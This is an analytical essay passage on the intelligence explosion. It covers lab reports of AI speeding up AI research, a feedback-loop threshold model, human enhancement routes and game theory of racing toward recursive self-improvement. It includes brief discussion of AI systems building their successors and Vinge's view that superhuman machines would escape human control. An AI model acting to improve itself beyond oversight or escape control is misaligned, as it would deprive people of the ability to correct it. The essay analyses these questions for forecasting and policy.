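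There is less evidence about tasks that resist automation, and nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Tom Davidson and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that Chan and colleagues cite, find that in theory, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could trigger an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. Ord notes that Davidson and Thomas Houlden have also modelled the transition, in which people and AI systems share the work and the AI share rises.

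### Physical limits and slow gains

Thorstad's physical objection rests on the difficulty of improving chips. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce too much heat when engineers pack them more tightly, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. But an explosion driven by software wouldn't need better chips at first. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Software has limits too. Chan and colleagues accept that the returns to research must eventually fall below 1, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

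Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Most advocates of an explosion don't need to claim that capability gains are faster than linear. Whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as it does with chess ratings, while an explosion depends on how much a given gain speeds up research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, stretching the capability scale makes measured capability rise more with better algorithms but makes research rise less with measured capability. Squeezing the scale does the reverse. In both cases the two effects cancel, so the strength of the whole feedback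 loop stays the same.

### What the laboratories report

Public benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that they can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. That evidence has to come from inside AI companies, which all have an interest in how it looks.

At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company also uses its own models to rate Claude's role in its AI research and development, on a scale designed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work that Claude "leads", meaning that it works autonomously with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude at least "collaborates"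 on over 90% of the work.

The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months, but that doesn't show how much faster research is going. Suppose this work used to take up 26% of researchers' time. If they handed it over completely and did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because some of what it leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

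*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two quantities that such figures conflate: the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. A company could automate most tasks and still gain little if each automated task used a great deal of compute. The paper also notes that developers report different statistics and that there is no agreed measure.

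OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

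These numbers measure how much researchers use agents, not how much the agents achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still counts as one agent-workday. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents did. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, though it doesn't expect the overall pace to rise as fast as these measures.

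Anthropic has come closer to measuring productivity. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a March 2026 survey in which 130 employees estimated how much the company's Mythos Preview model increased their output. The median estimate was fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, citing METR research showing that developers overestimate what they gain from AI.

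It isn't clear how much a fourfold productivity gain would speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace through higher staff productivity would require about ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that making staff work five times as fast would be enough. A true fourfold gain would nearly double the pace by Redwood's guess, but would be far from having a large effect by Anthropic's estimate.

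### Whether progress has sped up

AI capabilities are rising faster than before, as would be expected if AI were greatly speeding up AI research. But the largest measured acceleration came too early for AI to have caused it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Nine months later, AI still wrote only a few per cent of the code at Anthropic. More likely causes are the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

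A later jump is harder to explain away. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, estimates from Anthropic's graph that the model scored about eight points higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on which model starts the new trend. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if that model is Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times as fast if it is Opus 4.6, and two or three models are too few to tell which is right. The jump may also be temporary, because Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new class of larger models, and a company can't move up a size every two months. Ramez Naam, the novelist who debated Dvorsky about the singularity, rescaled the score to match the public index and got a less impressive result, though his graph may contain errors, according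 to the post.

Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records 8%, that the effective computing power behind AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, whose title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. These forecasts are of different events. An AI system could build its own successor without starting an explosion if each successor were only slightly better and took longer to build than the last.

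### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop by asking whether AI progress would keep accelerating if developers hired nobody and bought no more chips. An explosion driven by software alone would require at least this "self-sustaining acceleration," as they call it.

In the feedback loop, more research effort produces better algorithms, which make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. The strength of each of these three links is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. If it is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, and progress accelerates by itself.

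1. **From research to algorithms.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so developers need a third as much compute to reach a given level of capability. Research staff and computing power have also roughly tripled each year. Since both sides have grown at the same rate, the authors set this link at 1.
2. **From algorithms to capability.** On the Epoch index, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. The authors assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms does the same. In the units of their model, this link is 6.5.
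3. **From capability to research.** This is the link that nobody has measured well, so the authors work out how strong it would have to be. The product of the three links exceeds 1 if the third exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by about 15%.

They then compare this threshold with the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, each point has added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well below the 15% threshold. Gains of 15% per point would have made staff roughly ten times as productive.

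Even the 9% is probably too high. Staff tend to overestimate their gains, and research needs more than labour, so making people four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the authors think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

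The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, some for the main stage of training and some for the whole development process. If we still assume that research effort triples each year, the same formula gives quite different results depending on which estimate is used.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Strength of the first link | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
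|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Threefold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| Tenfold | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, the reported 9% would already meet the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would weaken the first link and raise it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

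This is decent evidence that the loop isn't far above the threshold, but not that it is safely below it. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI has not yet sped up research enough to trigger an explosion but is probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Spurts that run out

Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because the loop could weaken again. Suppose developing a model depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, the same computers would get only twice as much done. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the results, such as making existing code run faster,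 and less with inventing new designs for AI systems.

The same imbalance could produce an explosion that most people would hardly notice. AI systems might become extremely good at mathematics and improving algorithms while making only ordinary progress in medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might also discover a method that makes AI better at everything.

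Klainerman is much more sceptical. He accepts that AI can already improve parts of the process used to train it. For example, AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests algorithms, has improved algorithms used to train its own language model. But he compares this to trying to make a living cell from simple chemicals. Biologists have produced many of the components, but in seventy years they have not got them to sustain one another. He also doubts that a system trained to do better at goals set by people could invent something like calculus, because he can't see what score this would have improved.

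The comparison with biology illustrates that a loop can fail even when every part works separately. It is less persuasive as a forecast, because AI research can accelerate while people are still involved. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this can happen if AI multiplies what human researchers achieve by enough. AI also may not need an idea as deep as calculus to make the next AI system considerably better, since many past gains came from more data, better training methods and faster code.

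### Avoiding an explosion by default or by choice

So far, AI has progressed without an intelligence explosion, and nobody has had to give up any AI to prevent one. If the returns to research are low, or if compute is a hard bottleneck, this could continue indefinitely. People could then avoid a software-driven explosion without limiting how fast they pursue AI.

If the returns are high, developers would have to choose to avoid a singularity by limiting how much AI does in AI research, or how fast they scale it up, while they continued to improve AI for other purposes. These are hard to separate because a system that is good at programming in general will also be good at the programming that AI research requires. Improving AI for ordinary commercial software would therefore make an intelligence explosion easier to start, even if nobody intended one.

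AI progress could still accelerate through hardware, even if returns in software research are slow. The threshold calculated above assumes a fixed stock of chips, but more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips help train better AI. This route takes longer because it requires new factories and power stations.

Better measurements could show which situation people are in, and several are within the companies' reach:

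- **The gain from a better model.** A company could randomly assign some research teams a new model and others its predecessor, then compare what they accomplish. This would replace the weakest number in the calculation, which now rests on a staff survey. A gain well above 15% per index point would suggest that the loop already sustains itself.
- **The need for compute.** Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper version would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute, an explosion driven by software is unlikely.
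- **The pace of algorithms.** Public estimates of training compute have been poor since 2024. Better figures would show whether algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year, which is enough to move the threshold from 15% to 7%.
- **Spending on AI labour.** No company publishes how much of its research budget goes on running AI systems. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how fast research effort is growing, and so can't calculate the returns to it.

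Independent researchers can also test whether agents can do the whole job. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI models each had six days and the same computing budget to improve the same basic language model. A second stage tested whether they could improve it further using feedback from its users. In such tests, it matters whether the agents that produce the best models keep doing so when the next round starts from their own work, with no extra time or compute.

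## Whether enhancing human beings leads to a singularity

Enhancing human minds might set off an intelligence explosion even without AI. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines seems to apply just as well to people. Improving people is partly intellectual work, so people with better minds should find better ways to improve minds, and the people they improve should find still better ways.

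The loop is slower for genetic enhancement than for AI, though. Once a developer has trained a better AI system, that system can start work on its successor the same day. A geneticist who discovers how to have more intelligent children doesn't become more intelligent herself, and she has to wait for the children to grow up before they can help her.

### Vinge's case for amplification

Two of Vernor Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence were computer networks and close interfaces between people and machines. Vinge called work on these intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. People were already doing this, mostly without noticing, because every improvement in how they find and share information adds a little to their natural intelligence.

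His main reason was that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a mind. To amplify a mind, people only have to add to one that already works, whereas to build one from scratch they would first have to work out what they are and then reproduce all of that in machines.

The claim that building a mind from scratch requires understanding how minds work has become less plausible. Developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of data without understanding in detail how the resulting systems work, let alone how human minds do. The claim that a working mind can be improved without such understanding is true of small gains, such as giving somebody a search engine. It is less obviously true of large gains, which may require changes to parts of the brain that nobody understands well.

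Most of the projects Vinge recommended involved computer tools, including software to help groups think together and mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments. The chess teams are the clearest test of his idea, and at first they did very well. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Such teams are still superhuman, as Vinge hoped, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little in normal play.

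### Which methods can be extended

Chalmers judges whether a way of making minds could lead to much better ones by asking if it is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it and that the improved method yields more intelligent systems. Most software is extendible, but ordinary reproduction isn't. He points out that improving how people have sex would not make their children more intelligent, though genetic engineering might change this.

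Whole brain emulation also fails the test beyond a certain point. Once a computer model of a woman's brain thinks exactly as she does, adding detail makes it a more faithful copy of her but doesn't make it think any better.

Chalmers doesn't cover every kind of enhancement, but the test is easy to apply to others. Cloning clearly fails it, because a clone can't have better genes than the donor, and spending more money or making more clones won't change that. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, estimates that cloning the most gifted people could produce children three or four standard deviations above average on a trait, which would be a huge gain for most families but would still not exceed the donor's genetic potential.

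Genetic selection can keep improving for a while, since doctors can use better predictions and choose among more embryos, but it eventually runs out of useful variants to select. A brain implant joins a computer to a brain, and only the computer is easy to improve.

### Selecting embryos

Embryo selection is the only form of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can then test a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or IQ. The parents choose which embryo to transfer first.

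*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. It assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with 15 for IQ in the whole population. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples and found that choosing the best of ten embryos instead of a random one gained 11.5 points on average.

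A short formula gives the same answer:

gain = *σ* × *m*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs, and *m* is how many standard deviations above average the best embryo is expected to be. For ten embryos, *m* is 1.54. It grows slowly, to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, because each extra embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

The other factor, *σ*, depends on how good the predictor is. Siblings differ from one another less than strangers do, with about half the genetic variance. If a predictor explains a share *R*² of the variation in IQ, then roughly

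*σ* = 15 × √(*R*²/2)

A predictor would have to explain half the variation in IQ to get the 7.5 points that Shulman and Bostrom assumed. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, puts the accuracy of an existing IQ predictor at 4.9%.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the predictor explains 50% | Gain if it explains 4.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
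| 5 | 8.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.6 points |

Other estimates for the best of ten vary mainly because researchers disagree about how good predictors can get. Branwen put the ceiling at 9 points and the gain with the best predictor of 2016 at about 3. The sceptical analysis puts the ceiling at 6, even with an ideal predictor. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) expected the top-scoring embryo to be only about 2.5 points above the average of its siblings, and they stress that any one such child's adult IQ could still fall within a wide range.

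Real couples also rarely have ten embryos. A typical IVF cycle produces four or five, according to *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*. The best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When Branwen included such losses for two groups of real patients, the expected gain in 2016 fell to 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other.

The companies claim larger gains. *How to Make Superbabies*, an advocates' account, says that Heliospect's tests could raise a child's IQ by 3 to 7 points, depending mostly on the number of embryos. The lower figure is plausible for a couple with many embryos. A gain of 7 points from ten embryos would require a predictor that explains about 18% of the variation in IQ, nearly four times the 4.9% above. Nobody can check the claim against adults yet, because the first baby from an embryo selected on several polygenic scores was born in mid-2020.

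*How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview by the psychologist Russell Warne with Jonathan Anomaly, discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Parents also consider other things, such as disease risks, and an embryo that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years. Even on their generous assumptions, selecting the best of a thousand embryos would raise a child's IQ from 100 to 124, which is well within the ordinary human range.

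### Many generations in the laboratory

The gains could be far larger if laboratories repeated the selection before anyone was born. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom call this iterated embryo selection. They assumed the new sperm and eggs would mature in six months or less, so ten rounds could be done in about five years.

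If every round added 11.5 points, eight rounds would take the average from 100 to 192, and ten would take it to 215. IQ scores are designed to follow a bell curve, on which only about one person in a billion scores above 190. Nobody knows what a score of 215 would mean, because there is no one at that level to compare with. With the 4.9% predictor, ten rounds would add only about 36 points.

Simply adding the gains from each round makes both totals too high. Each round uses up some of the variation that the next round needs, and predictors become less accurate as embryos differ more from the people in the original data. Scientists would also have to avoid the effects of inbreeding, either by using many donors or by devoting some of the selection to it. With many donors, the child would be only distantly related to most of them, and parents who wanted a child of their own might lose interest.

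Even so, MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) argued that this might be the only kind of intelligence amplification, apart from emulation, with effects large enough to change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says it could in theory lead to superintelligence.

The main obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably turn human stem cells into healthy eggs and sperm. Most of the progress has been in mice and rats. Branwen guessed that iterated selection was more than ten years away and that the first embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. He also warned that success in animals doesn't guarantee a method for people. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many observers expected human clones to follow, but as far as anyone knows, none have.

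### Gene editing and drugs

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so in principle it could add variants that neither parent has. Doctors already use it to treat disease. Regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023, and in 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare liver disease with an editor made for his mutation. In each case the doctors knew of one specific change that would help.

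Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. If a typical edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of ten points would take fifty edits, all in the right place and without damage elsewhere. According to Branwen's analysis, editors could safely make only a few.

Editing also requires knowing which variants cause differences in IQ, which selection doesn't. A variant can predict IQ merely because people tend to inherit it along with a nearby variant that has the real effect. That is good enough for choosing an embryo, but editing only the predictive variant wouldn't change IQ.

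No one has shown that gene editing makes a person more intelligent. The best-known attempt to enhance embryos was meant to protect against HIV. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, but the edits didn't match the natural variant he was trying to copy. Many countries forbid such births.

Writing whole chromosomes from scratch would avoid the limit on the number of edits, since scientists could choose every variant at once. Branwen estimated that synthesizing a full human genome would cost about $1 billion and was more than 15 years away.

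Drugs have the great advantage of working on adults, but the existing ones do little. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate tend to improve attention or memory slightly in healthy people, and the effect ends when the drug wears off. A higher dose is often worse than a moderate one, so these drugs fail the extendibility test. Iodine probably has the largest proven effect on intelligence of any chemical. Severe deficiency in early life lowers IQ by about 12 points, and a little iodine in table salt prevents this, but that only restores normal development, and people who already get enough gain nothing from more.

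### Brain implants

Implants have made impressive progress, nearly all of it in restoring abilities that people have lost. In 2023 two Californian teams turned the attempted speech of paralysed people into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024. He learned to move a computer cursor by thought, but healthy people can already control one with a mouse and need no surgery.

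Vinge thought in 1993 that a brain link carrying even 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, he thought, but only if surgeons knew the fine structure of the visual system and could place a vast web of electrodes very precisely. He expected that adding a new pathway to those already in the brain would be harder still. He also suggested putting the electrodes into animal embryos so that the brain could grow around them.

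A faster connection between the brain and a computer wouldn't make anyone much more intelligent by itself. Your eyes can take in a page at a glance, but you still need minutes to understand a difficult one. An implant would have to help with the understanding, either by changing how the brain's circuits work, which nobody knows how to do, or by doing some of the thinking on a chip. The second approach would be much easier to extend because engineers can replace the chip or update its software. But as the chip did more of the thinking, the implant would become an AI system with a human attached, much like a modern chess program with a human partner.

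Chalmers also counts a brain that thinks partly with nonbiological parts as an artificial system, so a sufficiently intelligent one would be AI of greater than human level. He expects the biological part to hold the rest back, because neurons are slow and the brain's architecture may limit how well it can think. He therefore suspects that enhancing brains without replacing their biological core could start an intelligence explosion but not carry it very far.

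In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes two ways people could enhance themselves further. Doctors could replace the brain part by part over time, or they could scan it, load the result into a computer and enhance it there. Either way, people who wanted to match nonbiological minds would probably become nonbiological themselves.

### Emulating brains

To emulate a brain, scientists would need to record its structure, learn how each part behaves, and run a model of the whole thing on a computer. They have made the most progress on recording structure. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and its volume is more than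 a million times that of the mouse sample.

A wiring diagram also isn't enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts at a given moment or how the worm's experience changes it. Larger maps will help, but how fast they are growing is a poor basis for predicting when human emulation will arrive.

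If human emulation did work, it would remove most of the delays in the other routes. An emulated brain is a program and a file recording its current state. Anyone with enough computers could copy the file, and the copy would have the original's education and memories. A company could make a thousand copies of an outstanding chemist in an afternoon. If its hardware ran each copy at fifty times human speed, each would do a year's thinking in about a week.

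Copying a mind or speeding it up doesn't make it more intelligent, which is why Chalmers says that emulation needs help from some other method. But emulation would make such a method much easier to find. Researchers, who might themselves be emulations, could change one part of an emulated brain, test the altered copy on a set of problems, and return to the saved version if it did worse. There would be serious ethical objections, since the copies might be people, but the experiments would be fast and repeatable, unlike experiments on living brains.

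### How long each loop takes

How quickly enhancement could lead to further enhancement depends on its generation time. Ord borrowed the term from subjects such as population growth, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born. For genetic enhancement, the term keeps nearly its original meaning. An enhanced child spends nine months in the womb and at least twenty years growing up and learning before she can do original research, so three generations take at least 62 years.

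Iterated selection doesn't shorten a turn of the loop, however fast the laboratory works. The embryos in each round have better predicted traits than those in the last, but embryos can't think of improvements to the method. Ten rounds in a laboratory therefore belong to a single turn. They greatly increase how much each turn adds, but if they take five years, they also make it longer.

| Route | What one turn includes | Shortest plausible turn | Three turns |
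|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection or editing | Pregnancy, upbringing, education | 21 years | 62 years |
| Iterated selection, ten rounds | Five years in the laboratory, then the same | 26 years | 77 years |
| Drugs | Discovery and trials | About 10 years | About 30 years |
| Brain implants | Design, surgery, trials, learning to use them | About 5 years | About 15 years |
| Emulation | Altering a copy and testing it | Weeks or less | Months or less |

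The figures for drugs, implants and emulation are rough guesses. Regulators could greatly lengthen the times for drugs and implants, and reckless self-experimenters could shorten them. The genetic figures are firmer because childhood is hard to shorten. Even if prodigies began research at fifteen, three rounds of ordinary selection would take 47 years.

Ord proved that a feedback loop can't produce a mathematical singularity if its generation time never falls below some fixed minimum. He was writing about AI and doesn't apply the result to people, but the proof doesn't depend on what each cycle produces. We can therefore infer that genetic enhancement can't cause a singularity of this kind on its own, provided that each round of enhancement has to wait for children to grow up. This holds even though children are born every day rather than in batches, because Ord gets the same result for continuous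 growth with a fixed delay.

Growth without a singularity could still be fast in principle, but with generations about 21 years apart, each would need to bring enormous gains. A hundredfold gain would take about a thousand years if each generation were 10% more capable than the last, and about 145 years if each were twice as capable. Three generations would be enough only if the gains themselves grew very quickly, say from twofold to fourfold to sixteenfold. In all of these cases, each generation would have decades to look at the results before deciding whether to continue.

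A singularity in Vinge's sense, however, requires only a mind greater than any human one. One successful turn of iterated selection might produce such a mind about 26 years after the laboratory work began, even if nobody attempted a second. A society that enhanced people only genetically could therefore avoid an intelligence explosion and still have Vinge's singularity when the first enhanced children grew up.

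### Enhanced people working on AI

Enhanced people could work on AI instead of further enhancement, and each round of improvement in AI takes months. MIRI raised this possibility in 2013, suggesting that iterated selection might speed up the development of general AI more than the work needed to make it safe, because development is easier to divide among many people.

Small average gains in IQ could matter because they have their largest effect at the top of the range. If every child gained 3.6 points, roughly twice as many would score above 145, and if the gain were 11.5 points, about nine times as many would. But Branwen doubts that IVF will ever exceed about 10% of births in the United States. If one child in ten gained 3.6 points, the number above 145 would rise by only about 11%, and only some of those children would choose to work on AI.

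Genetically enhanced children might grow up too late to speed up AI research much. Suppose AI researchers are 40 years away from a system that can take over their work, and a programme of genetic enhancement starting today will double the pace of research once the first children grow up. The pace stays the same for 21 years, and the remaining 19 years of work then take nine and a half. The enhanced children bring the date forward from 2066 to about 2057. If the system is only 15 years away, they have no effect, because they will still be at school when it arrives.

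Enhancements that work on adults avoid this delay, but an ordinary AI assistant already enhances people far more than any drug or implant. Anthropic's staff guessed that a new model had made them four times as productive, which would be intelligence amplification in Vinge's sense. They then used their time to build the next model. This is the loop that Vinge expected from interfaces and networks, and most of its power comes from the AI.

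Whether enhancement leads to a singularity therefore depends on the method. Emulation could lead to an intelligence explosion without any separate AI project, though Chalmers would call the emulations AI. Implants could do the same if people let them take over more and more of their thinking. Embryo selection and gene editing could raise intelligence very gradually by themselves, but they could contribute to an explosion only by producing better AI researchers or people who later developed emulation. Cloning and today's drugs can't start a self-improvement loop, and would do little for AI research beyond adding some capable or alert researchers.

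A ban on AI research that still allowed human enhancement would not rule out an intelligence explosion. To do that, it would also have to cover emulations and any implant that does a person's thinking for them, even though someone recovering from a stroke might have good reason to want such an implant.

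## The argument that competition makes it inevitable

In 1993, Vernor Vinge claimed that if a singularity can happen, it will. His claim depends on the view that no ban would hold, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. In Chalmers's terms, Vinge denied that any motivational defeater could last. Fisher and Severini note that rivalry was new to his argument. His 1983 column had already presented the singularity as inevitable, but made no claim about how people compete.

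Vinge gives the argument in a few sentences, and it has roughly four steps:

1. It is possible to create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Every advance in automation on the way there gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever makes it.
3. People and states are competitive, so somebody will always take such an advantage.
4. A ban stops only those who obey it, so it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

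He used the same reasoning against building safety rules into a superhuman mind. Rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than one without them, so competitors would choose the more dangerous machine.

Vinge admitted that the first step of the argument might be false. The second is weaker than it looks because it concerns advances that leave their makers in charge. A company saves money by automating its accounts, but it may gain nothing by building a mind it can't control. Vinge expected people to lose control, since he wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. On his own view, then, the final advance offers the winner of the race no obvious advantage. He could reply that the competitors won't know which advance is the final one, or won't believe the warnings.

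The fourth step is most convincing when only one country bans something. After a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute objected that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company that was investing over $53 billion in AI. But if all governments enforced the same ban, the "someone else" would have to be a lawbreaker. How far a lawbreaker could get depends on how much equipment the work takes and how easy it is to hide.

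### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without relying on rivalry. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

This condition is easy to meet, because it only requires research to continue on a broad front, even if nobody is working on the capability in question. As instruments and understanding improve, a neglected technology becomes easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough. Something like this has happened with language models. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train a new language model from scratch, which it did after one general instruction. The new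 model was poor, mainly because it was so small, but a few years earlier the same job would have required an expert.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that people never manage to develop it. Or there might be only one route to an important capability, and people might never take it even though they continue research in other areas. Avoiding a singularity by choice would be an example of the second exception.

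The conjecture also has no date, and Bostrom stresses that people may obtain a capability without ever using it. It is therefore compatible with people knowing how to build a superintelligence and never building one. But they would have to keep deciding not to. If the chance that somebody builds one anyway is 1% a year, the chance that somebody does so within a century is 63%. Whether the yearly chance is that low depends largely on what people expect to gain by building one, which is a question for game theory.

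### A game in which racing always pays

Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, imagines two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. A player who starts it gets a benefit of 1 but also causes an expected harm of *r*, which falls equally on both players. If both start, the harms are added together.

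With *r* at 0.75, the payoffs are:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You race** | You −0.5, rival −0.5 | You 0.25, rival −0.75 |
| **You hold back** | You −0.75, rival 0.25 | You 0, rival 0 |

Racing gets you 0.25 instead of 0 if your rival holds back, and −0.5 instead of −0.75 if your rival races. Racing is the better choice either way, so two sensible players both race and end up with −0.5 each, although both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and roughly the situation Vinge describes.

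The dilemma exists only when the level of danger, *r*, is between 0.5 and 1. If *r* is lower, both players gain when both race. If *r* is higher, racing leaves a player worse off whatever the rival does, so neither should start.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma in another way. It assumes that a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety then falls behind, so each country cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula subtracts nothing for the harm a country might suffer from its own AI, which makes racing the best choice by assumption. The paper leaves this harm out on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while loss of control is a future one. Governments may well think this way, but that doesn't show that they are right to.

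The danger is also easy to overlook when it builds up slowly. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns more in every round by being unsafe, and two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance that no disaster wipes out their winnings. The safe pair does better once the total risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, but players can't see this from the payoffs in any single round.

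### A game in which restraint is stable

The harms don't have to add up. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project would then add no further risk. Conitzer works through this case with *r* at 1.5, so that the expected harm to the winner is greater than the prize:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You race** | You −0.5, rival −0.5 | You −0.5, rival −1.5 |
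| **You hold back** | You −1.5, rival −0.5 | You 0, rival 0 |

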